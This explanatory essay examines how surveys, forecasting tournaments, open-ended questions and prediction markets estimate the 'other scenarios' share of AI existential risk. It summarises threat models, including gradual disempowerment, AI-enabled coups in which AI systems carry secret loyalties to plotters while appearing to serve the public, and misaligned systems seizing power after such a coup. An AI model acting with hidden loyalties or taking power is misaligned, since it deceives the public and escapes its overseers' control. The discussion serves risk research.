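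Suppose a survey asks 75 AI risk specialists to name one scenario each, and someone sorts the answers into 20 kinds. Eight kinds come up repeatedly and account for 63 answers, and the other 12 kinds come up once each. The estimated chance that a 76th specialist would name a kind of scenario nobody else had named is 12/75, or 16%.

The table compares this with Schipper's formula, using θ = 1. It includes a second invented survey that also has 75 answers and 20 kinds but only two unique answers.

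| Method | Kinds expected in 75 answers | Chance of a new kind, 12 unique answers | Chance of a new kind, 2 unique answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with α = 0 | 5 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Formula with α = 0.25 | 9 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Formula with α = 0.5 | 18 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Good–Turing | no prediction | 16% | 2.7% |

Schipper's formula depends only on the number of kinds, so it gives the same result for both surveys. The Good–Turing estimate differs between them and is more sensible, because if nearly every scenario has come up at least twice, there are probably few left that specialists would name. The expected number of kinds gives a partial check on α, since somebody who had α = 0 before the survey expected about five kinds and should be surprised by 20.

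### What the 16% refers to

The 16% is the chance that the next person will name something new. It is not a second measurement of the 20% for "other scenarios", which was the probability that, if AI has caused an existential catastrophe, the cause is something not on the list.

How often people name a scenario depends on how well known it is as well as on how likely they think it is. Thirty specialists might name a takeover by a single AI system because it was the first scenario they read about, even if they each give it a probability of 5%. The count of 12 unique scenarios would be the same whether they warranted a combined probability of 1% or 60%. It would be better to ask each specialist which scenario she thinks is most likely. The 16% would then estimate how often the next specialist's answer would be missing from those already collected. That is closer to what the residual is about,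 but it is still not the probability that such a scenario caused the catastrophe.

The answers are not independent draws either. Specialists read the same essays and talk to the same colleagues, which mostly lowers the estimate. If each of the 12 people with a unique answer had persuaded one colleague to give it too, in place of a common answer, no scenario would be unique and the estimate would be zero, even though the field would have missed just as much as before. Respondents who try to sound original raise the estimate, because they offer unusual scenarios instead of familiar ones.

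The estimate also depends heavily on who sorts the answers. If the sorter decides that four of the unique answers are variants of common ones, the estimate falls to 8/75, or 11%. If she splits some of the common kinds more finely and ends up with 20 unique answers, it rises to 27%. The 2020 survey's own categories overlapped, so two careful sorters could easily disagree by this much.

The most serious limit is that respondents can only name scenarios they have already thought of. A danger that no specialist has imagined will never appear among the answers, however many people the survey reaches. The Good–Turing estimate therefore covers only scenarios that somebody in the field could describe but that the survey has not yet collected. It does not measure the unforeseen part of the residual, which could be large even if the estimate were zero.

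Within that limit, the estimate helps researchers decide whether to ask more people. If the estimate is 16%, ten more specialists chosen in the same way should add one or two scenarios. If it is 2.7%, researchers would need to ask nearly 40 more to expect one new scenario, and their time would be better spent looking for scenarios that none of their colleagues has in mind.

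## Whether the residual shrank after new threat models were named

Nobody appears to have asked the 2020 question again, so the median of 20% for "other scenarios" can't be used to tell whether the probability rose, fell or stayed the same.

People who have since studied the subject don't seem to know of a repeat either. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews for the research organisation FAR.AI, McLean (2024) referred readers who wanted a more rigorous treatment to a survey "from a couple of years ago" with 135 respondents, apparently the 2020 survey, which was sent to 135 researchers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) wrote that data were lacking on which safety arguments and scenarios experts find most plausible.

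One reader told Clarke and colleagues about plans for a broadly similar survey, but it would have asked about the components of scenarios, such as how quickly AI takes off and which technical approach it uses. These components could be combined into tens of millions of scenarios, and the survey would not have produced a residual comparable to the one from 2020.

The remaining evidence is indirect. It consists of what respondents remembered in 2020, what the newer threat models contain, and which questions later surveys included instead.

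### What each view predicts

Suppose researchers describe two new threat models after a first survey, and a second survey of the same people adds both to its list of scenarios. Respondents gave 25% to "other" in the first survey and now think the two new scenarios deserve 8% combined.

If they had counted those scenarios under "other", they move the 8 points to the new options and the residual falls to 17%.

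If they conclude from the discoveries that more is missing than they had thought, the residual may return to 25%, and the 8 points then come from the five old scenarios.

The residual may also fall just because the list is longer. The last column of the table uses the simple model of partition dependence, with a pull of 0.3 toward equal shares. It assumes that respondents had already counted the new scenarios under the five old ones, so their belief about what lies outside the list has not changed.

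| Average answer (%) | First survey | Points move out of "other" | "Other" refills | The list is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five old scenarios | 75 | 75 | 67 | 63 |
| Two new scenarios | not listed | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| "Other" | 25 | 17 | 25 | 24 |

With eight options instead of six, a pull of this strength lowers "other" by about one point, and the strongest possible pull would lower it by about four. A fall of eight points would need another explanation, which could still be the neglect of catch-all options seen in the car experiments.

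A residual that hardly moves is harder to interpret. It could mean that respondents expect as many undiscovered scenarios as before, or that they never thought the new scenarios belonged under "other". The probabilities given to the old scenarios fall in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Researchers would have to ask respondents where they had counted the new scenarios in the first survey.

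A real group would also include people of every kind. If half of them moved 8 points out of "other" and the rest refilled it, the average would fall 4 points to 21%, even though no individual's residual fell by 4 points.

### What respondents remembered in 2020

In their report on the 2020 survey, Clarke and colleagues wrote that almost every scenario except "Superintelligence" had become salient only in the previous four years or so. In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field.

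The mean for "other" in 2020 was 25%. The residual shrank over the previous four years if a 2016 survey with only two options, "Superintelligence" and "other", would have produced a mean above 25% for "other", and it grew if that mean would have been lower.

The second clue suggests that the earlier average for "Superintelligence" was higher than the 15% to 18% of 2020, but it is unlikely to have reached 75%. Even if all of the 69% had started at 100%, and the other 31% had always been at 16%, the average would have been only 74%. It could have been higher if the 31% gave the scenario an unusually high probability, but it is hard to believe that so many people began close to certainty. So the residual outside the prominent scenarios of the day very probably shrank between 2016 and 2020.

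The drop in "other" is much weaker evidence of newly discovered threats than it sounds, because the list grew from one scenario to five. Listing war separately, for example, takes probability out of "other" even if nobody has discovered a new threat.

If the list stays fixed, the same clues suggest that the residual grew. When a respondent lowers the share for "Superintelligence", the share for everything else must rise. By 2020, respondents put an average of 82% to 85% outside "Superintelligence", and for most of them that share had presumably been lower when they started. The residual therefore probably fell relative to an updated list and rose relative to the original one.

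The rise relative to the original list fits the view that discoveries make people expect more discoveries. It could also have happened because specialists found reasons to doubt "Superintelligence" itself. Someone who became convinced that AI would advance gradually would have moved probability to other scenarios even if nobody had described a new one.

The 69% may not have been thinking of shares, either. The write-up does not specify whether respondents had to assume a catastrophe when answering this question, as they did for the main one. Suppose a respondent used to give "Superintelligence" an absolute probability of 10% and all AI catastrophes together 20%, and now gives them 5% and 10%. Her probability for "Superintelligence" has halved, but its share of the total is still 50%, so the share of everything else hasn't changed either.

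Respondents also relied on memory and may have misremembered what they once thought. They had entered the field in different years, so one person's change might cover fifteen years and another's only one. The 69% includes both people who went from 90% to 10% and people who went from 20% to 18%. The researchers used their own judgement of the literature to decide which scenarios were "salient", rather than the dates when each first appeared. The later history of these ideas shows that a scenario can be in print for years before most specialists treat it as a separate threat.

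### Gradual disempowerment

Unlike most stories about AI catastrophe, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for humanity to lose control without anyone or anything seizing power.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. Companies therefore depend on people to make things and to buy them. Governments that rely on taxes from citizens' work have a reason to keep citizens reasonably content.

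If AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose business to companies that don't. As wages disappear, most people lose their influence over what the economy produces. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Using one social system to repair another may only move the problem. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, for example, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

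In the milder version, people remain comfortable but gradually lose influence over the economy's direction. In the severe version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues consider the permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe, and stress that it could happen without any AI system planning it.

Part 1 of "What failure looks like" is the closest of the 2020 survey's five scenarios to gradual disempowerment. Both describe a slow process that ends with people permanently losing influence, and Kulveit and colleagues list Christiano's essay as related earlier work. A respondent who read the option loosely would have counted gradual disempowerment under it.

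A stricter reader would not put gradual disempowerment under Part 1, which requires AI systems with the wrong goals. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from human interests even if each AI system does exactly what its operators specified. Suppose a shipping company replaces its staff with an AI system that runs the business just as the owners want. The system's goals are not at fault, but if every company does the same, the result may be the world that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. None of the other options fits this case well, so the strict reader would have put it under "other scenarios".

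Sources also differ somewhat on how new the idea is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such accounts, treats gradual disempowerment as part of a new class of scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues themselves trace parts of it to much earlier work. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values through evolutionary development. In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger urged researchers to consider the side effects of many AI systems interacting. When Clarke and colleagues published their results in June 2021, they could already point to well-received "failure stories" by Critch and Christiano.

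At least some specialists could probably have described something like gradual disempowerment when they filled in the questionnaire. For them, it was either a known scenario that the questionnaire didn't list or a version of Part 1. Others may not have thought of it until 2025, and it could have belonged to the unforeseen part of the residual only for them.

The label now covers more than one scenario. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a separate AI risk and defines it as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until some critical event triggers a catastrophe. Its flowchart, however, shows AI taking people's jobs until they cannot pay for basic needs. The account by Kulveit and colleagues does not require a final trigger. If the trigger in the paper's definition were a war that AI had made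 possible, the 2020 list did include an option that covered it.

### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and colleagues, describes the other threat model. It argues that a small group of people could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. The most likely plotters are the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

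A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse. Forethought describes three ways AI could change this. Leaders could replace these people with an AI workforce loyal only to them. Somebody could build secret, hard-to-detect loyalties into AI systems, which would then serve the plotters while appearing to serve the public. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI systems that are better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

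This fits the 2020 list better than gradual disempowerment does, since a coup that created a permanent dictatorship would count as Misuse.

Respondents could still have classified such a coup differently. Someone who associated Misuse mainly with terrorists and engineered viruses might not have thought of a president or company director. Someone else might have doubted that a coup counts as an existential catastrophe, since dictatorships usually end. If the army resisted the coup and the fighting became a nuclear war, the case would belong under War, because the survey excluded such wars from Misuse.

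A coup could also turn into a takeover by the AI systems themselves. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the systems and could not easily use other people to control them. If the systems then kept power, a respondent could attribute the outcome to Misuse, "Superintelligence" or Part 2 of "What failure looks like", depending on how many systems there were and which step the respondent considered decisive.

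| Option in the 2020 survey | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | Poor fit, since many systems gain influence slowly | Fits if a single system quickly takes the power for itself |
| Part 2 of "What failure looks like" | Fits only if systems trained to seek influence take over in the end | Fits if several such systems exploit the coup |
| Part 1 of "What failure looks like" | Fits on a loose reading | Poor fit, since the plotters get what they want |
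| War | Fits if the decline ends in a war that AI made possible | Fits if the coup leads to such a war |
| Misuse | Poor fit, since nobody intends the outcome | Fits if the new regime lasts |
| "Other scenarios" | Fits on a strict reading of Part 1 | Fits for those who understood Misuse narrowly |

These ambiguities limit how much the residual could have fallen. Suppose a repeat survey listed gradual disempowerment and coups as options, and respondents gave each 10%. If, in 2020, they would have counted half of the probability of gradual disempowerment and a fifth of the probability of coups under "other scenarios", the new options would lower the residual by 5 + 2, or 7 points. The other 13 points would come mostly from Part 1 and Misuse.

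Both parts of that sum are guesses, and nobody can replace them with data now, because respondents would have to say where they would have put a scenario that many of them have since read a good deal about. A reader comparing the surveys could easily conclude that the field had found 20 points' worth of missing scenarios when most of those points were already on the list under different names.

A repeat survey would also have no agreed list of threat models to use. *Solving the Right Problem*, a project by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute to review existing threat models systematically, starts from the complaint that the field has no consolidated overview of them. Until it has one, what "other" covers will depend on which threat models each questionnaire lists.

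### A survey of specialists in 2026

Of the later surveys, the one held in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, had the respondents most similar to those of the 2020 survey. The organisers published results from the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, and described them as leaders and key thinkers in the field.

The attendees' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with a mean of 34% and a range from 5% to 95%. The published results don't divide that probability among scenarios, and the question didn't require AI to be the cause. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

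Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One would not have counted a future with AI systems in charge as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, and added that such a future might not be bad.

The survey did distinguish kinds of risk in its question about resources, where respondents rated whether the field should direct more or less effort to each, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, which includes the coups described above, had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more effort on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

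These ratings can reflect how neglected a danger is, so they should not be read as probabilities. Suppose a specialist thinks misaligned AI is three times as likely as a human takeover to cause a catastrophe, but it already receives nine tenths of the field's attention. She could reasonably ask for more work on human takeover without having changed her mind about which danger is greater. At least one respondent said their answers were mainly about neglect.

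In the comments, one critic also questioned the ratings because widely read memos by prominent people, which were on the reading list, had promoted work on human takeover before the meeting. An organiser replied that attendees had themselves upvoted many of those memos, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. The same critic found the question confusing, because some people may have imagined a larger total budget and others a fixed one, where any increase requires a cut elsewhere.

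The result at least suggests that a repeat of the 2020 survey would need a separate option for human takeover, which the original grouped with terrorism under "Misuse". Separating the two would lengthen the list of options even if specialists' views had not changed.

### Interviews, agreement scales and single probabilities

McLean's interviews were closer in substance to the 2020 question. Between March 2023 and February 2024, he asked 17 AI safety experts whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how it would most likely do so. They answered in their own words, so there was no list or catch-all option.

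Seven of them accepted some version of a misaligned AI takeover, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean warns that the remaining eight did not necessarily disagree, because not every topic came up in every interview. Some of the other answers are hard to place on the 2020 list. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems which cannot learn and follow social rules would destroy people's trust in banks, courts and other institutions, and that the economy might never recover. Gradual disempowerment also came up, before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper on it.

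Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, gave a probability of about 5% to extreme inequality that becomes permanent and about 1% to an AI takeover. If those were the only catastrophes she considered possible, and they could not both happen, inequality would account for 83% of her total. On the 2020 questionnaire, much of that share might have gone under "other scenarios", where it would have reflected a firm opinion about a known danger rather than an expectation of unknown ones.

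Four of the 17 leaned strongly toward the opposite position. They expected a complicated chain of events that no simple story could capture, and McLean often had to press people for anything concrete. This looks much more like recognized unawareness, although a person who expects several known processes to combine in a messy way may not be missing any scenario. Four out of 17 is also a share of people, while the survey's 20% to 25% is a probability, so the closeness of the two figures is meaningless.

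Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academic researchers, out of about 1,090 he had contacted. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as whether people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly. None of the statements was about which scenario was most likely to cause a catastrophe, so the survey has no residual. One answer to an open question about the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI is relevant to the newer threat models. The respondent named the idea that the risk comes from rogue AI and not from slow harms that accumulate across society.

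*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critical opinion article in Scientific American, counted three AI Impacts polls of the field since 2016. Repeated polls can show whether the residual shrank only if they ask about it. The 2023 survey asked AI researchers several versions of a question about extinction. In the general version, 1,321 people gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Each answer was a single number for all causes, so someone who wrote 5% could have meant a war, a rogue system or something nobody had described.

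Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put that question to 241 language models and added a list of four causes, from which they had to choose one: malicious use, a competitive race to deploy AI, failures within organisations, or rogue AI. On average, 88% of a model's answers were rogue AI and 10% were the competitive race.

That list had no "other" option, so the residual had to be zero. Choosing one cause also doesn't show how a respondent would divide the probability among them. A model would name rogue AI every time whether it gave rogue AI 99% or gave it 40% and each of the other causes 20%. Kauk also thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, because the models probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts.

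His list is more useful as an example of how the same scenario can be classified differently over time. Its race category includes companies automating human labour until society depends on AI, and evolutionary pressures that eventually displace humanity. A respondent with gradual disempowerment in mind would probably have chosen the race, whereas in 2020 the same person would have hesitated between Part 1 and "other scenarios".

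### Whether hearing about a threat changes the answer

Even if one of these surveys had repeated the 2020 question exactly, the difference in respondents would confound the comparison. Different groups give very different answers to the extinction question, for example. The median answer from a Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) fell between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

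Kestin and Soares avoided this problem by surveying the same people before and after a discussion. Soares gave a short talk arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average probability of catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Prior familiarity made a large difference. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their probability afterwards and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Field also asked people for their views before and after they read a short text, but he gave each person one of four texts at random. These included a vivid account of the near future and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and he could not show that any of the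 texts had an effect.

Neither study measured a residual. The Harvard audience had also chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and may have felt some pressure to agree with its co-author. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if arguments mainly change the minds of people who have not met them before. Most of the specialists in the 2020 survey were probably closer to the ten experts than to the newcomers in their familiarity with the arguments. Publishing a threat model that their colleagues had been discussing for years might change their beliefs little, but a later survey that listed it separately could still lower the probability given to "other scenarios".

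## Other ways to estimate the residual: subtraction, open answers and markets

The length and wording of a list can change how much probability people give to "other". Researchers can avoid this by leaving the option out and inferring the residual from answers to different questions.

### Total risk minus named causes

The simplest method is subtraction. People estimate the total risk and then the risk from each named cause, and the difference is the residual.

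The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected the estimates needed for this calculation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants were specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They estimated the probability of human extinction, which the institute defined as a population below 5,000, and of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They also estimated the probability of each outcome from particular causes.

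Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports the superforecasters' medians. The sums and the table's two bottom rows are calculated from those medians.

| Superforecasters' medians for 2100 | Extinction | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 4% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 0.012% | 1.8% |
| Other causes not due to humans | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
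| Sum of the named causes | 0.47% | 7.98% |
| Total, from a separate question | 1% | 9.05% |
| Left over | 0.53% | 1.07% |
| Left over, as a share of the total | 53% | 12% |

By this calculation, more than half of the extinction risk and about an eighth of the catastrophe risk come from causes the tournament did not name.

Neither figure can confirm or correct the 20% from the 2020 survey. Like Ord's row for AI, the AI row here already includes scenarios that nobody has described. The residual in this table covers causes other than AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and nature, and some of those are familiar. Man-made climate change, for example, has no row, so its share falls into the residual.

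The figures for 2050 suggest that the method is also flawed. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by then was 0.3%, compared with 0.03% for extinction from AI, 0.01% from nuclear weapons and 0.0014% from non-human causes. They gave no pathogen estimate for 2050, but even if the whole 0.012% for 2100 applied by then, the named causes would add up to only 0.053%, leaving 82% of the total unexplained. It is hard to believe that these forecasters put four-fifths of the risk on causes that nobody had asked them about.

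### Why medians leave a gap

The medians for individual causes need not add up to the median total, as in the 2020 survey, so subtraction can produce a residual even when no forecaster has one in mind. Suppose one forecaster mainly fears AI, another nuclear war and a third pathogens. Each gives 1% to the feared cause and 0.01% to each of the other two, for a total of 1.02%. The median for each cause is 0.01%, so the three medians add up to only 0.03%. Subtracting this from the median total of 1.02% leaves a residual of 0.99 percentage points, or 97% of the total, although each forecaster assigned the entire total to named causes.

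The gap would disappear if the forecasters ranked in the same order on every cause, because every median would then come from the same person. The institute found that tournament forecasters who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so the gap should be smaller than in the example but not disappear.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) went back to the individual forecasts, about 160 for each question, and pooled specialists with superforecasters. Grilo converted each forecast for 2100 into a constant annual risk and left out answers of exactly zero, on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident that humans will survive. His averages make it possible to repeat the subtraction in several ways. The named causes here are AI, nuclear weapons and non-human causes, so the residual includes pathogens.

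| Annual extinction risk | Total | Sum of the named causes | Left over, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0287% | 0.0142% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0.0136% | 0.0065% | 52% |
| Mean | 0.165% | 0.149% | 10% |

The geometric mean multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root, which reduces the influence of very high answers. Like medians, geometric means for separate causes don't add up to the geometric mean for the total. Ordinary means do add up if the same people answer every question, and they leave a residual of only 10%. Including the zeros raises that to about 11%. Most of the 50% therefore seems to come from the choice of average.

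Converting to annual risk also helps. Someone who gives two independent causes a 50% chance each by 2100 should give a total of 75% rather than 100%, because both might occur. The equivalent annual risks are 0.885% for each cause and 1.76% for the total, which is almost exactly the sum of the two.

Means have a different weakness, because a few pessimists can dominate them. The highest annual risk anyone gave for non-human causes was 0.885%, or 50% by 2100. With 150 answers above zero, that one answer accounts for about 70% of the mean for those causes.

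The 10% therefore mostly describes the people who were most worried. Suppose one person gives a total of 50%, with 45 points from named causes, and another gives a total of 0.1%, with 0.02 points from named causes. The residual is 10% of the first person's total and 80% of the second's, so the average share is 45%. Subtracting the mean for named causes from the mean total leaves a residual of about 10% of the mean total, because the second person's numbers are too small to affect it much.

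It would be better to subtract within each person's answers and then average the shares. This requires the individual forecasts and can't be done from Grilo's averages.

### Overlaps and mismatched questions

Subtraction makes the residual too small when causes overlap. Suppose a forecaster gives 3% to AI, 3% to nuclear weapons and 1% to something else, and both 3% figures include the same 1% chance that an AI system starts a nuclear war. Her total is 3 + 3 − 1 + 1, or 6%. The two named causes also sum to 6%, so subtraction gives a residual of zero instead of 1%.

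Another difficulty is that participants gave their pathogen estimates in separate surveys before and after the main tournament, without giving reasons, as Williams explains in the institute's post on biological risk. The institute kept the pathogen questions out of the tournament because it worried that participants might produce dangerous information while discussing them. The estimates in the table come from the post-tournament survey, which fewer people completed.

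The summaries disagree on the size of each group. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams reverses the numbers. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions. Williams also says in one place that 73 superforecasters completed the later survey, but in another that 77 contributed to the extinction estimate. The abstract of the tournament's journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), gives neither count.

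These discrepancies hardly affect the extinction figure. If the pathogen estimate were ten times higher, the residual would still be 42%. The catastrophe figure is much more sensitive to them, because raising the pathogen estimate from 1.8% to 2.87% would reduce the residual to zero.

For the experts, subtraction means combining answers from different people. The median expert put the probability of extinction from all causes at 6%. AI experts gave 3% for AI, the seven biological-risk experts who answered gave 1.01% for pathogens, and a commenter on the announcement quotes 0.55% as the experts' figure for nuclear weapons. These add up to 4.56%, which leaves 24% of the 6% total unexplained, before any allowance for non-human causes. But the seven biological-risk experts might have given a total quite different from 6%, so the 24% may reflect differences between the groups more than missing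 causes.

Even when the same people give both estimates, the total and its parts must refer to the same outcome. The institute's follow-up study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics' median was 0.12% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and 30% for a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including major declines in population and very low well-being. Subtracting the narrow estimate from the broad one would leave a residual of more than 99% of the broad estimate, nearly all of it because the definition and period changed.

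The answer format also affects estimates. Commenters on the announcement discuss a separate test in which members of the public gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower when they saw examples of rare events and were then asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts had mostly formed views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a modest effect would make the subtraction unreliable if participants gave the total and the causes in different formats.

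### Subtraction within one kind of risk

Williams describes a case closer to the AI survey, because it concerns scenarios within a single technology. Experts gave a higher overall probability than superforecasters did to pathogens, especially engineered ones, causing mass deaths. But the two groups gave fairly similar answers when the institute asked about specific pathways, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons.

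Williams offers two possible explanations. One or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for the pathways, or the experts may have had in mind pathways that the questions did not cover, such as an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen. Under the second explanation, the gap would be a residual of known scenarios, since Williams can give an example. Asking the experts in a follow-up question what else they had in mind might have shown which explanation was right.

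The Forecasting Research Institute has since started repeatedly surveying a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth round's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the probability of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity, both from any cause and from AI. The institute calculated AI's share separately for each respondent, which avoids the problem with medians. The median expert attributes 67% of the total risk this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and about 30% if progress is slow.

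The other 33% or 70% is the risk from everything except AI, which could be mostly nuclear war and pandemics. To find the residual among AI scenarios, the panel would have to divide the AI risk into scenarios and leave the total as a separate question. Overlap would still be a problem. Respondents who gave AI a high share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. Someone who thinks this way would probably also find it hard to separate AI-enabled war from misuse.

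Nobody can yet check any of these residuals against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. This gives little reason to prefer either group's estimates of the residual.

### Asking without a list

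An open question doesn't need a list of scenarios. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

They invited 99,516 randomly chosen authors of recent AI preprints and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% of those invited finished it. The final dataset contained 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which included some text in response to the open question.

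The team first tried software that sorts texts by topic, but it didn't help. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team reduced these to 51, including one for answers that fitted nowhere else, and assigned each answer to up to three categories. The published percentages add up to about 137%, so the average answer fell into about 1.4 categories.

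| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| General concerns | 1.7% |
| Unspecified safety worries | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

An unprompted answer shows that the respondent was already aware of a danger. Comparing such answers with choices from a list can also help show how the list affects people's attention. When the same researchers picked from a list of negative effects elsewhere in the survey, their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In their own words, 8.8% mentioned misinformation, 4.0% privacy, 1.2% security and 0.9% fraud. The comparison is rough, since the open question asked for a single worry and some fears about criminals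 were counted under malicious use. Still, many researchers seem to have recognised cybercrime as a danger when they saw it listed, even though few thought of it first.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in public debate. It shows that few AI researchers put that danger first, but not how many take it seriously or how likely they think it is. A researcher who gives human extinction a 10% probability may still worry most about losing her job next year, because what worries someone most also depends on how bad and how near the danger is, and on whether anybody else is dealing with it. Even if all 3,718 people had given extinction a probability of 5%, the share naming it as their main worry could have been anywhere from zero to 100%.

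The share also depends on how answers were sorted. "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" was put under existential risk, while a fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" was put under disempowerment. Combining existential risk with alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety worries and disempowerment would bring the share to up to 12%, depending on how many answers were in more than one of these categories. That grouping is probably too broad, since a worry about AI making important decisions today need not be about extinction. Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and points out that the 3% figure leaves out a larger group worried about the alignment or control of future systems.

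The category closest to recognized unawareness is "general concerns", whose published example is "Unexpected negative outcomes". Its 1.7% amounts to about 63 people, some of whom may just have given a vague answer. Other people may have expressed a fear of the unknown as a worry that AI is a black box or that even experts don't understand it. Few people are likely to name an unknown danger when asked for their biggest worry, because a known danger is easier to write down. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers expect few surprises.

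Open answers can also contain a catch-all. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, but Karanam found that few described a specific case. She suggests that "misuse" can work as a catch-all when the writer doesn't specify who misuses the system or how. An answer such as "it can be misused" could refer to an engineered virus, a student's essay or nothing in particular, and no method of sorting the answers can determine which the writer meant.

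If the team published the individual answers, other researchers could look for threat models missing from existing lists and count those mentioned only once for a Good–Turing estimate. But most respondents were not specialists in AI risk, and the question was not about catastrophes. Researchers who wanted to find missing threat models would have to ask for them directly.

### What happens to "other" in a market

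In a prediction market, people buy shares that pay, for example, £1 if an outcome occurs and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 25p for "other" means that traders give it roughly a 25% chance. Prices change continuously, so a market could show how the residual changes on the day somebody describes a new scenario. However, the meaning of the price depends on how the rules treat "other" when the operator adds an answer.

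Suppose a market on the cause of a future AI catastrophe prices misalignment at 50p, misuse at 25p and "other" at 25p. A trader owns 100 shares of "other", worth £25. The operator then adds gradual disempowerment as a new answer.

Under a splitting rule, she receives 100 shares in the new answer and keeps her 100 shares in "other", which now covers less. Her shares still pay £100 whenever they would have paid before. The new answer and the narrower "other" should therefore start at a combined price of 25p, perhaps 10p and 15p. This matches the version of reverse Bayesianism in which "other" was an old event and the new scenario takes its probability from it.

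A narrowing rule would leave her with only the shares in the smaller "other", and their value would fall to £15. Traders who expected this would pay less from the start. If they thought there was a 25% chance that the true cause was not on the current list, but that the operator would add it before settlement in four out of five such cases, a share in "other" would be worth only 5p. The price would then depend as much on how diligently the operator updates the list as on how likely the true cause is to be missing from it.

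The rules also affect whether people publish new scenarios. Under the splitting rule, a researcher with a convincing new scenario could buy "other" cheaply, publish, and sell at a profit once other traders took it seriously. Under the narrowing rule, publishing could cost her the investment, so she would do better not to publish.

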